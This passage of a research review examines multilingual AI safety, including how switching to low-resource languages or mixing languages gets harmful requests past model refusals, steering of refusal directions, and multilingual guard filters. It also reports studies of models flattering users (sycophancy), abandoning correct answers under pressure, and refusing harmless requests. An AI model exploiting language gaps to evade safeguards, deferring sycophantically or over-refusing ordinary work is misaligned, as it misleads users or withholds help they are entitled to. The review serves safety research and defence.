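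For requests that mixed English with another language, the harmful response rate depended less on how much text exists in that language. Llama's rate was 82% for Yoruba and 46% for Guarani. Ifebi and colleagues think that mixing disrupts how a model identifies the language, but their main measurements of activations cover only plain translations and so do not test this explanation. Akinode and colleagues found the opposite effect in six newer models, where mixing in English slightly lowered the rate. The two studies mixed the languages differently, and Akinode and colleagues counted irrelevant responses separately.

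For plain translations, the activations suggest that refusal fails differently in the two lowest tiers. The team trained a classifier for each language to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. In tier 3, the classifiers' AUC was at least 0.85 even though the models often failed to refuse, so the harm signal was present but contributed too little to the refusal direction. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC approached chance (0.5) in the later layers, so the signal itself was weak.

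The team also calculated five refusal directions for each model. Only the first separated harmful from harmless requests in many other languages, and even it barely did so in tier 4 languages. Refusal may involve several directions in English, but only one of them seems to be widely shared across languages.

### Where the accounts conflict

Wang and colleagues and Oppong and colleagues reached seemingly conflicting conclusions about whether refusal is universal because they measured different things. Wang's team changed the English refusal direction inside the model and measured how often the model refused, while Oppong's team measured whether harmful requests in other languages activate that direction on their own. Ivanova's results show that a model can respond to the direction even if requests do not activate it. Adding the English direction reduced compliance with harmful Bashkir requests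 from 88% to 41%, although the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one at the layer where it was added.

Differences in measurement explain only part of the conflict between Aziz and colleagues and Oppong's team. If the average scores of harmful and harmless requests differ by 5 points in English and 0.4 in Twi, the retained signal is 8%. But if scores within each Twi group vary by only about 0.1, the AUC is still close to 1. A small positive retained signal can therefore be consistent with the results of Aziz and colleagues.

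The negative values are harder to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues. If harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones, the AUC will usually be below 0.5. Yet Aziz and colleagues found AUCs far above 0.5 in Amharic and Swahili, using Llama and Qwen models of about the same size. For Qwen, the two teams measured at neighbouring layers, 15 and 16. The results may differ because the teams used different requests, or because the direction was calculated from ten languages in one case and from English alone in the other. Applying both measures to the same requests would help to resolve the disagreement.

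Findings on whether models detect harm at all depend on the test. The three studies below used different harmless requests and trained their classifiers in different languages.

| Study | Harmless requests | Languages used for training | AUC in languages with less text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Unrelated to the harmful ones | Ten high-resource languages | Mostly above 0.85 |
| Balani and Panda | Similar to the harmful ones | English | 0.56 to 0.79 (Qwen) |
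| Ifebi and colleagues | Matched to the harmful ones | The language being tested | At least 0.85 in tier 3, near 0.5 in Yoruba and Zulu in later layers |

Swahili appears in all three studies. A classifier trained on English distinguished harmful Swahili requests from similar harmless ones only moderately well, while one trained on Swahili did better. This suggests that the models encode much of the information about harm differently in Swahili than in English. Datta and colleagues found the same pattern with their detectors of wrong answers.

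In Yoruba, the models seem to detect only obvious harm. Aziz and colleagues could separate harmful requests from unrelated harmless ones, but the classifiers in *Minionese* struggled with closely matched pairs even when trained on Yoruba. Part of the failure therefore lies in how the models represent harm, contrary to the title of Aziz and colleagues' paper. The paper itself concludes only that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures.

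### Open and closed models

All these measurements come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the comparisons between languages used small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It is unclear whether the strongest closed models, whose activations outsiders can rarely see, fail in the same way.

Some closed models may differ little in how often they refuse across languages. Akinode and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused harmful requests about as often in six African languages as in English. It may represent harm more consistently across languages than the small open models do, or it may have had safety training in more languages. We can't tell which from refusal rates alone.

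Even open models of similar size refuse harmful requests at very different rates. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 4% of harmful requests in Amharic, while Gemma 2 9B refused 73% of the same requests.

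## Sycophancy, toxic text and unnecessary refusals

A model that refuses every clearly harmful request may still agree with a user's plan for tax evasion, insult people in its writing, or refuse an ordinary question because one word in it looks alarming. Refusal rates for harmful requests don't measure these failures.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested it in 38 languages and on 33 topics, from diet and pop culture to illegal activities and mental health treatment. In each prompt, a user states an opinion and asks the model to confirm it. In one, the user has started eating only meat and asks whether plants are mostly toxic to people.

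The models did not write their own answers, because garbled text in a language such as Lao would be hard to grade. Instead, the team paired each prompt with two ready-made replies, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed, gave a balanced answer or refused. They then calculated how probable the model found each reply:

score = [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token N)] / N

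N is the number of tokens in the reply, and dividing by it keeps long replies from scoring lower just because they are long. If a model gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30, and the score is the mean of these, −1.54. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply scores higher.

The study made about 1.1 million of these comparisons with six open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters. It grouped the languages into 19 high-resource languages, 14 with less text (such as Hindi and Tagalog), and five that are almost absent from the data usually used to train models to follow instructions (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia).

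| Model | High-resource | Less text | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 32% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | 43% | 45% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37% | 47% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 53% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 27% | 39% |
| Sarvam-M | 21% | 20% | 57% |

Every model had its highest rate in the last group. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M did about as well in the middle group as in high-resource languages. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training and tokenisers that cover the middle group's languages better.

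However, a model that could not understand the text would choose the agreeing reply about half the time, and the highest rates in the table are close to half. Mistral's rise from 28% to 57% may therefore mean that it stopped favouring disagreement, not that it began to favour agreement. Some models were well above chance, choosing the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on the most dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Copying could explain part of this excess, since models favour words already in the text and an agreeing reply tends to repeat more of the user's words.

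The gap between the first and last groups was about as large on dangerous topics as on neutral ones. For Qwen it was 19.8 percentage points on topics such as drug use and 18.2 on topics such as entertainment. Extra caution on dangerous topics therefore did not shrink the language gap, though how often the models agreed with dangerous and harmless opinions may still have differed.

Shah and colleagues also found that sycophancy rose with the number of tokens per word in general-purpose models, and they call the results for Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M causal evidence that tokenisation matters. But those two models differ from the others in both training data and tokenisers, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of each. Adding language family and script to a statistical model explained much more of the variation than resource group alone. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 13 of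 the 18 scripts belong to only one language in the study, and a model with a separate term for each script can fit those languages almost perfectly.

### Giving way or not knowing

A model may agree with a false claim in Khmer because the user made it, or because the model lacks the relevant knowledge in that language. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) separated these cases by asking factual multiple-choice questions twice, first without pressure and then with a challenge to the model's answer, such as telling it that most people disagreed. The study counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer.

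On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen 2.5 7B abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English and 10% in Japanese, although it initially answered more questions correctly in English. GPT-5.4 mini abandoned 26% in English and 23% in Japanese. All six languages in the study have plenty of text, so the results are weak evidence about low-resource languages, but they show that a model can be most sycophantic in its strongest language.

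The study also shows how a lack of knowledge can be mistaken for sycophancy. On the same questions, Llama 3.1 8B changed 49% of its correct answers under pressure and 79% of its incorrect ones. About 48% of its initial answers were correct, and it changed 65% of all its answers. If it answered only 20% of the questions correctly in another language but changed correct and incorrect answers at the same rates, it would change 73% overall and look more sycophantic by a simple count. Changing a wrong answer after a challenge may also be right, but Pokharel and Agrawal count any such change as deference, even if the new answer is correct.

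*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that three closed models from 2024 (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) were much less sycophantic than earlier models when given opinions written like tweets, but that their sycophancy still varied by language. This study, too, covers only languages with plenty of text.

### Insults and hateful text

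Researchers call text toxic if it is rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) was the main early multilingual test. The researchers collected 425,000 passages in 17 languages, mostly by cutting web documents in half, and had models continue a sample of them. An automatic service, Perspective API, scored each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1.

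They conclude that toxicity increases as language resources decrease, but the differences were small for GPT-3.5, the strongest multilingual model in that comparison. Its average toxicity score was 0.197 in the languages with the most text, 0.207 in the middle group and 0.216 in those with the least. The chance that at least one of ten continuations was toxic rose from 26% to 29% and then fell to 27% across the same groups. Even the group with the least text consisted of languages in class 3 of Joshi and colleagues' six classes, which have far more resources than languages such as Quechua. Scores were high in Hindi and Czech and low in Russian and Dutch, so the amount of text was not the only influence.

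The scores also overstate how often an ordinary user would see toxic text, because Jain and colleagues deliberately chose many toxic documents for the models to continue. A low score can reflect poor writing. The smallest BLOOMZ model had the least toxic output, but its continuations averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5.

*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) tested models by asking them to write hateful tweets in languages used in Singapore. The models produced hateful output most often in Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), Malay and Tamil. Mistral and Llama 3.1 wrote hateful tweets about half the time or more in several languages, while GPT-4o mini and SEA-LION, a model built for Southeast Asia, did so less often in most languages. Llama 3.1 also had a high rate in Chinese, which has abundant text. Because the prompts asked for hateful text, the results partly measure refusal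 and can't be compared directly with those of Jain and colleagues. Neither study shows how often current models insult someone who asked an ordinary question.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused every request would never help with a harmful one, but it would be useless. Researchers therefore also test for unnecessary refusals, often with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to get an edge in an online exam rather than how to cheat in it.

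Akinode and colleagues also tested harmless counterparts of their 100 harmful requests. The table shows the share of each set refused in English and the average share refused across six African languages.

| Model | English: harmful | English: harmless | African: harmful | African: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 72% | 93% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 46% | 89% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 45% | 76% | 41% |
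| DeepSeek 3.2 | 100% | 48% | 71% | 39% |

In the African languages, GPT-5.2 refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests than Claude Opus 4.8 but was hardly safer. It gave harmful help with 3.2% of the harmful requests, compared with 3.5% for Claude, and refused 17 percentage points more of the harmless ones. DeepSeek was worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in the African languages than in English. Its refusal rate fell by 29 points for harmful requests but by only 9 for harmless ones.

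None of the eight models tested on harmless requests refused more of them on average in the African languages than in English. But seven of the eight gave fewer useful answers in the African languages, because more of their replies were irrelevant or incoherent. DeepSeek answered 41% of the harmless requests in English and 28% in the African languages. The refusal rates are surprisingly high even in English, and they rely on GPT-4.1's labels, which the team checked against native speakers' judgments only for harmful requests.

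Models less often refuse harmless requests that don't look harmful. Aziz and colleagues used ordinary instructions as their harmless set, and models generally kept answering them in low-resource languages, even where they also answered harmful requests.

Some older models do refuse ordinary questions. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages, including 125 harmless ones such as a question about the capital of Kerala. Mistral 7B refused 77 of the 125 harmless prompts in Punjabi (61.6%). Across all prompts and languages, it refused 35% and gave unsafe responses to 46%, while Grok-3 refused 12% and gave unsafe responses to 1%. Mistral's unsafe rate includes factual errors as well as dangerous help, because GPT-4o, which graded the responses, was told to count both as unsafe. GPT-4o could also label an appropriate refusal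 as safe, so the refusal rates may be too low.

The amount of text in a language does not reliably predict unnecessary refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used pairs of harmful and harmless requests with nearly identical wording. Before extra safety training, Llama refused 25% of the harmless requests in Amharic and 6% in Chinese. Olmo, another open model, refused 7% in Amharic and 48% in Czech. Perhaps Olmo's Amharic was too weak for it to recognize the words that triggered refusals in Czech.

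Greater safety in a language can also come with more unnecessary refusals. Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *LinguaSafe* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a vulnerability score of 14 in English, 7 in Arabic and 6 in Thai, where lower is safer. But the model was overly cautious about harmless prompts in Arabic and Thai. The researchers suggest that its safety training lacked borderline examples in those languages. The model was less safe than in English in the two languages in the study with the least text, scoring 24 in Bengali and 27 in Malay.

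### Stated values and cultural differences

Developers often describe in English how a model should behave, for example that it should not endanger a user's health. These studies all judge answers in other languages by standards the researchers set, not by a developer's description. A difference in behaviour between languages may therefore be a failure to follow the developer's values, a gap in knowledge or a reasonable response to a different culture.

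The model that recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe clearly failed, because a toxic product is dangerous in any culture. The model may have the same priorities in Hausa as in English but lack the information that the products are toxic. If so, more training in refusing requests would not help. In 2023, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to a question about self-harm when asked in Thai and Swahili but safe answers when asked in English and Chinese, so missing information is a less likely explanation there. Both cases are single examples and do not show how often people seeking health or crisis advice get dangerous answers.

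Such comparisons can be difficult. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that the question of whether Brahmins are superior to other castes received an unsafe label in English and Hindi but a safe or ambiguous one in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. The question is about the same society in every language, so a cultural difference is an unlikely explanation. They take the difference in labels as a sign that users can get around safeguards by switching languages. But they define the labels as describing the model's answers, which would mean the English and Hindi answers were the worse ones.

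The finding that only 12.8% of prompts received the same label in all 12 languages is also less alarming than it sounds. If each answer independently had an 85% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would get it only 14% of the time. Grading errors would lower that figure further.

Some differences in a model's behaviour between languages are legitimate, because the same value can require different answers. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) note in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that a word can be a slur in one community and an expression of solidarity in another. A model told not to insult people may therefore need to avoid the word in one conversation and accept it in another. It is less clear what counts as a failure when the topic is political opinion. In one of Shah and colleagues' prompts, a user praises authoritarian government, and the reply they treat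 as not sycophantic is that democracies are generally better at protecting individual liberties. A model that prefers this reply in English but not in Burmese might be more sycophantic in Burmese, or it might have learned different political views from Burmese text.

Laws differ too, and Ning and colleagues consulted local laws when they wrote test questions about crime. But language is only a rough guide to which laws or customs apply, since someone who asks a legal question in Tamil may live in India or Sri Lanka.

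## Safety training and filters for more languages

Developers can try to make a model safer in a low-resource language by training it further, adjusting it while it answers, or filtering its inputs and outputs. Most of these methods draw on English, which has far more safety data than any other language. How much they help a Yoruba speaker depends on whether they work in languages they weren't trained on and how many harmless requests they block. It also matters whether anyone who speaks the language has checked the results.

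### Learning from English preferences

Much safety training uses pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred and one not. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to score the preferred response higher, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs to make the preferred response more probable relative to the other.

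Both methods need pairs of responses in every language, and for small languages developers usually get these pairs by machine translation. If the translation garbles both responses, the model learns little from the label that marks one as better.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use the model's English preferences to set a target for other languages. They measure how strongly a model prefers the safe response with the "reward gap":

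gap = average log-probability per token of the safe response − average log-probability per token of the unsafe response

The table shows the average gap in Llama 3.1 8B for 100 machine-translated pairs, next to its harmful response rate on the same requests.

| Language | Gap | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% |
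| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% |

A gap of 1.58 means that a typical token of the safe response is about 4.9 times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe one. In Swahili the two are almost equally probable, with a ratio of only 1.05.

MPO trains the model to minimise the average of this quantity:

loss = (β × gap in the other language − original English gap)² + ‖h − h₀‖²

The constant β keeps training stable. In the second term, h stands for the model's activations at the end of the English request and h₀ for the same activations before training, so this term penalises changes to how the model handles English. If β is 1 and a request has a gap of 1.6 in English and 0.1 in Swahili, the first term is 2.25. It falls to 0.25 when the Swahili gap reaches 1.1 and to zero at 1.6, where it stops widening the gap. DPO, by contrast, always favours a larger gap, even on a badly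 translated pair.

The team used Google Translate to translate 100 English pairs into six languages, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on all 700 pairs, including the English originals, with several methods. These are the harmful response rates on MultiJail.

| Language | Before training | DPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| Korean | 52.4% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 22.9% | 12.4% |
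| Swahili | 37.8% | 37.1% | 10.8% |

DPO barely changed the rate of unsafe responses in Swahili, while MPO cut it by more than two-thirds. The rates probably include irrelevant responses, because the team counted only meaningful refusals as safe. MPO helped Gemma 2 9B less, lowering its rate from 14.6% to 7.9% in Swahili and from 20.3% to 16.5% in Bengali.

The choice of target language matters a great deal. When Zhao and colleagues used Swahili's own gap as the target for Llama, the model's rate in Swahili rose to 82%. For Qwen 2.5, which had extensive training in both English and Chinese, Chinese was a better target than English. The method therefore needs one language in which the model is already safe.

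MPO did not make the models noticeably less capable. Llama's average score for conversations outside English went from 4.81 to 4.92 out of 10, and its accuracy on multilingual knowledge questions fell by 0.7 percentage points. None of these tests measures whether the model refuses harmless requests more often. The safety tests covered only languages in the training data, so they don't measure MPO's effect in other languages, such as Yoruba or Quechua. GPT-4o graded the responses, and LLM judges are less reliable in low-resource languages.

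Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *English as Defense Proxy*, also start from the observation that models respond more safely in English, and try to get them to apply their English safety knowledge to requests in other languages.

Other training methods have had side effects. In 2023, Deng and colleagues had a model generate its own multilingual safety examples and fine-tuned ChatGPT on them. Harmful responses fell by about 6 percentage points for plain requests and 21 points for requests with a jailbreak, but the team found a trade-off between safety and usefulness. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues describe an attempt to train open models to copy an OpenAI model's refusals, which in some cases raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 16.6 points. Ambiguous refusals in the training data contributed to this increase, and removing them reduced it. The review also cites evidence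 that fine-tuning a model on a new language can weaken its safeguards even if all the new text is harmless. Anyone adapting an open model to a small language therefore has reason to retest its refusals.

### Whether reward models do no better than chance

Some researchers doubt that further training after pretraining can fix the problem. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, write that reward models in low-resource languages pick the right one of two responses only 49% to 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A chatbot trained on random scores would learn nothing about safety, so they argue that developers must build safety into pretraining.

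The figure of 49% to 50% comes from two versions of one reward model in *The Language Barrier* (2024). The researchers machine-translated English preference pairs into other languages and trained the model on the mixture. The first version picked the right response 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones. The second, trained with an extra kind of example, scored 65.9% and 49.9%. The low-resource scores are averages over five languages (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu).

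The reward model was weak even in high-resource languages. Bad translation could also explain part of the result. If translation into Kamba erased the difference between the harmful and harmless responses in some pairs, a perfect judge would also score 50% on those pairs.

Lucas and colleagues also cite *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), which tested 25 reward models in 23 languages. The ten best averaged between 68% and 84%, and the lowest score any of them had in a single language was 57.5%, in Persian. Reward models scored up to 13 percentage points lower outside English, but these results are well above chance. Most of the 23 languages have plenty of text, so the results cannot settle the question for Hausa or Igbo either.

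Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the figure rests mainly on the 2024 study and needs replication. They also write that it holds for models of any size, but a test of one reward model cannot show this. Newer reward models cover more languages. *mR3* (2025) presents a set trained for 72 languages, but also reports that existing reward models still perform worse outside English.

The original study's results on training are more mixed than the 50% figure suggests. The study measured how often Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses after different kinds of training, excluding irrelevant responses.

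| Training | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| RLHF with the multilingual reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Fine-tuning on translated examples | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Meta's own safety training | 35.6% | 57.0% |

RLHF with the weak reward model barely helped in low-resource languages. Fine-tuning directly on translated examples, which needs no reward model, helped more, and Meta's training helped the most. All three helped much less than in high-resource languages. The study also tried a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. After the same fine-tuning, its rate was 2.4 points lower in both low- and high-resource languages, so this modest amount of extra pretraining did not narrow the gap.

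Lucas and colleagues also tested 20 guard models on 50 dialects of English. Without further training, the models averaged 82.8% accuracy in standard American English and 67.1% in the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples shrank the gap to 0.2 points or less. In six dialects, the models still missed harmful content about 6 points more often than in standard English, which the team takes as evidence that later training cannot fully make up for pretraining. The much larger improvement from fine-tuning seems to be evidence against that conclusion.

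### Translated, adapted and local safety data

The quality of training examples may matter more than their number. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study of safety and preference training in Hindi, in which researchers translated English data with a large language model and discarded poor translations. The 40,000 examples they kept worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

Another option is to adapt the examples to local culture. The CultureGuard project had language models rewrite English safety data for other cultures, filtered the results and asked native speakers to check them. A guard model trained on 386,000 of these examples in nine languages did better on non-English tests than guard models trained on plain translations. It also worked in some languages not in its training data.

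LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore, includes local categories of harm and text in Singlish. Its developers found that adding simple translations to the training data made the filter worse. Translation can tone down insults or lose the intent behind them. Another team has built a translation method for Singlish specifically to preserve toxicity.

SEALGuard, a filter for Southeast Asian languages, was trained on a mix of local and translated prompts and blocked far more harmful requests than Meta's Llama Guard. This comparison is weaker evidence for the value of local data, because Llama Guard officially supports only eight languages, and Thai is the only Southeast Asian one. Any training in the region's languages would probably have helped. None of these projects separates the effect of local writing from the effects of data quantity and model choice. Most of them concern filters, so the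 benefit of local writing may be smaller for a chatbot's refusals.

### Adjusting activations while the model answers

If a model detects harm in a request but does not refuse, it may be possible to make detection lead to refusal without further training. Aziz and colleagues tested this on the three small open models whose refusals they had studied in 23 languages.

A classifier first uses the model's activations at one layer to label the request as harmful or harmless. It is trained mainly on ten high-resource languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The program adds a fixed amount of the refusal direction to the activations if the request is labelled harmful, and removes that direction otherwise. The amount added is calculated from scores in high-resource languages, as the upper quartile for harmful requests minus the lower quartile for harmless ones.

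A small addition would be enough to produce a refusal in a case like language A in the earlier example, where the harmful request scored just below the required level. In a case like language B, the harmful request scored below the harmless one, so a classifier based on that score could not be used to choose which of the two to adjust.

Across six low-resource languages, the average refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones, but the results varied widely between languages.

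| Model and language | Harmful refused: before | Harmful refused: after | Harmless refused: before | Harmless refused: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Swahili | 86% | 97% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Yoruba | 67% | 90% | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Yoruba | 44% | 87% | 40% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Sinhala | 41% | 75% | 12% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Amharic | 4% | 32% | 5% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Yoruba | 21% | 33% | 10% | 9% |

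In Yoruba, Gemma improved on both measures, while Qwen refused twice as many harmful requests but also almost half of the harmless ones, which would make it frustrating to use.

The comparison with rival methods shows why the table needs refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests. The rival method AdaSteer made Llama refuse 93% of harmful requests in Amharic, but also 84% of harmless ones. Given the same data as the new method, AdaSteer caused refusals of 53% of harmless requests on average.

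Aziz and colleagues also tried the method without any examples in the target language. Qwen and Gemma still improved, but Llama's average refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 32.5% to 24.3%, whereas it rose to 48.0% with the 64 examples. A developer who applied the method to an untested language without examples could therefore make a model less safe.

The adjustment increased answer time by about 2% or less and barely changed scores on a multilingual knowledge test. It may cause more refusals of harmless requests than the table suggests, because none of the harmless requests tested was chosen to resemble a harmful one. GPT-4o mini labelled the refusals, and people who checked 600 of its labels agreed with 92.5% of them. It mislabelled other answers as refusals more often than it missed refusals, so the refusal rates are probably slightly too high. The method requires access to a model's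 activations, which only the developer has for closed models.

### Safety instructions

A developer can also add a safety instruction to the model's input. *All Languages Matter* (2023) reports that prompts meant to bring out ChatGPT's existing safety knowledge substantially reduced unsafe responses outside English. This requires no training and works on closed models. *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to learn the safety prompt automatically from several languages at once. The learned prompt also gave some protection in languages not used to learn it, without substantially harming general performance.

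Researchers have seldom checked whether defences designed for English work in other languages. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* notes that only one of the published defences it discusses, MPO, had been tested in another language. It also tests two simple defences, a safety prompt and a small classifier that screens responses, on six models in ten languages. Both could be effective, but how well they worked depended on the language and the model. Native speakers checked a sample of the labels in every language except Swahili, where a check was probably most useful, so the evidence for Swahili is the weakest.

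### Guard models and what coverage means

Filters built on English data can fail badly in other languages. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares the F1 scores of several guard models on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Guard model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 41.5 |
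| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.5 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 75.2 |

WildGuard, which was trained on English data, is the best of the three in English but almost useless in Arabic. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is meant to cover 119 languages, and its score drops much less. But F1 doesn't count harmless text that a filter correctly lets through, so a filter that flags everything scores 89 on a test set that is 80% harmful.

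PolyGuard is another multilingual filter. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes its training data as 1.91 million exchanges between users and language models in 17 languages. Much of that data is machine-translated, according to *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of filters for Polish. Sabadin and colleagues note that Qwen3Guard's multilingual data also relies on machine translation.

Sabadin and colleagues tested both filters on harder sentences in eleven languages. Native-speaking experts wrote or validated the sentences, which included hateful statements without slurs or insults and harmless sentences that looked hateful, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. The table shows each filter's AUC for telling hateful sentences from harmless ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows the accuracy of individual native speakers, averaged over the two kinds of sentence.

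| Language | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| French | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

PolyGuard's 17 languages include Arabic and Hindi, yet it did little better than guessing in either. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, which a filter trained on Hindi in its usual script may not recognise, but script cannot explain the result for Arabic. A larger model did not help much in these two languages. Between the smallest Qwen3Guard and the 8B version, the average score rose from 0.65 to 0.81 in the other nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, and it stayed at 0.54 in Hindi.

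In Arabic, Qwen3Guard missed 63% of the hateful statements and flagged 29% of the harmless sentences, while PolyGuard missed 16% and flagged 69%. PolyGuard also flagged 61% of the harmless sentences in English. Qwen3Guard has a category for controversial content, which an operator can treat as safe or unsafe. When Sabadin and colleagues counted it as unsafe for the smallest version, that version flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless sentences in ten of the eleven languages.

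Both filters were built to judge requests to a chatbot rather than hate speech, and these sentences were chosen to be difficult, so everyday error rates should be lower. These differences may also explain why Qwen3Guard scored 88 in Arabic on RTP-LX but did so poorly here. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, so the test gives no figures for Yoruba or Māori, but it shows that listing a language as supported is weak evidence that a filter works in that language.

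The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) leaves most of the 119 languages untested. For languages other than English and Chinese, it uses RTP-LX (28 languages) and PolyGuard's test set (17 languages). Even if the two sets shared no languages, 74 of the 119 would remain untested.

A filter trained on data translated from English learns what counts as harmful in English. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which some people in Southeast Asia use to insult a person of Asian descent who has adopted Western values. An English safety dataset is unlikely to label the word as an insult, and translating the dataset into Malay would not add that label. Testing the filter on translated English prompts would not reveal the omission either.

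### Translating requests into English first

A service can translate every request into English and apply an English filter instead of training a filter for each language. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study of toxic text in which this approach outperformed multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. The approach needs a translation system but no safety data in the original language, so it can extend to languages that no guard model covers.

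Its weakness is that the filter judges the translation, while the model usually answers the original. The share of harmful requests it catches is:

share caught = p × c + (1 − p) × m

Here p is the share of harmful requests that are still clearly harmful after translation, c is the share of those that the English filter catches, and m is the share of the rest that it catches. If p is 0.8, c is 0.95 and m is 0.1, the filter catches 78% of harmful requests. Raising c to 1 would increase that only to 82%. A classifier trained directly on the language would be the better choice if it caught more than 82% with the same rate of false alarms.

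A translation system could turn a Bengali request about stealing a car into a harmless question about warming one up, a mistake similar to one in MultiJail. The filter would pass the translation, and a model that read the original Bengali could still help with the theft. Giving the model only the translation would prevent this, but the user would get an answer to the wrong question. If a translation instead made a harmless request look harmful, the filter would block it.

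Lucas and colleagues object that translation adds delay and expense, which matter most where connections are poor, and removes cultural context that may be needed to judge harm. They also point out that attackers can exploit the translation step. These are good reasons not to rely on translation alone, but a weak classifier in the original language would not necessarily be better.

### Letting speakers define harm

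Lucas and colleagues want communities to decide what counts as harmful in their own languages. They would keep a common standard for material that is dangerous everywhere, such as instructions for making weapons, and let the people affected decide on matters such as caste insults. Developers would report harmful responses and unnecessary refusals together for each language, and fluent speakers would check the results. The paper reviews existing work and does not test whether this process produces a safer model.

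The Aya red-teaming dataset separates harms recognised everywhere from those specific to a place. AfriHate covers hate speech and abuse in fifteen African languages, labelled by native speakers who know the local culture. Classifier accuracy on AfriHate depended heavily on the language. The AfriHate paper also describes cases in the Global South where platforms had no moderation, and others where keyword filters removed text that was harmless in context.

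Speakers of a language may disagree about what is harmful. In the French part of Sabadin and colleagues' test, individual annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful, which is why the filters appeared to do better than people there. It also matters who speaks for a community, because a government could present its own list of forbidden topics as the local standard. Lucas and colleagues report that at least 22 countries require platforms to use automated moderation to remove disfavoured speech.

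Communities may also decide not to supply data. Lucas and colleagues suggest that communities should be able to permit research while forbidding commercial use, and to keep a say in how others use the data later. They follow the example of Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, where Māori communities kept control of the language data they had collected.

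## Communities that publish AI-written text

People publish AI-written text even in languages they cannot read. The best-documented cases are on Wikipedia, which keeps a public record of nearly every edit. Its smaller editions also matter to AI developers, because an edition with a few thousand articles can be one of the largest collections of text in its language.

### The Greenlandic edition

Greenlandic is the official language of Greenland and has about 60,000 speakers, but they wrote very little of the Greenlandic Wikipedia. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), the Wikimedia Language Committee's decision to close the edition, estimates that only one or two Greenlandic users contributed to it in two decades.

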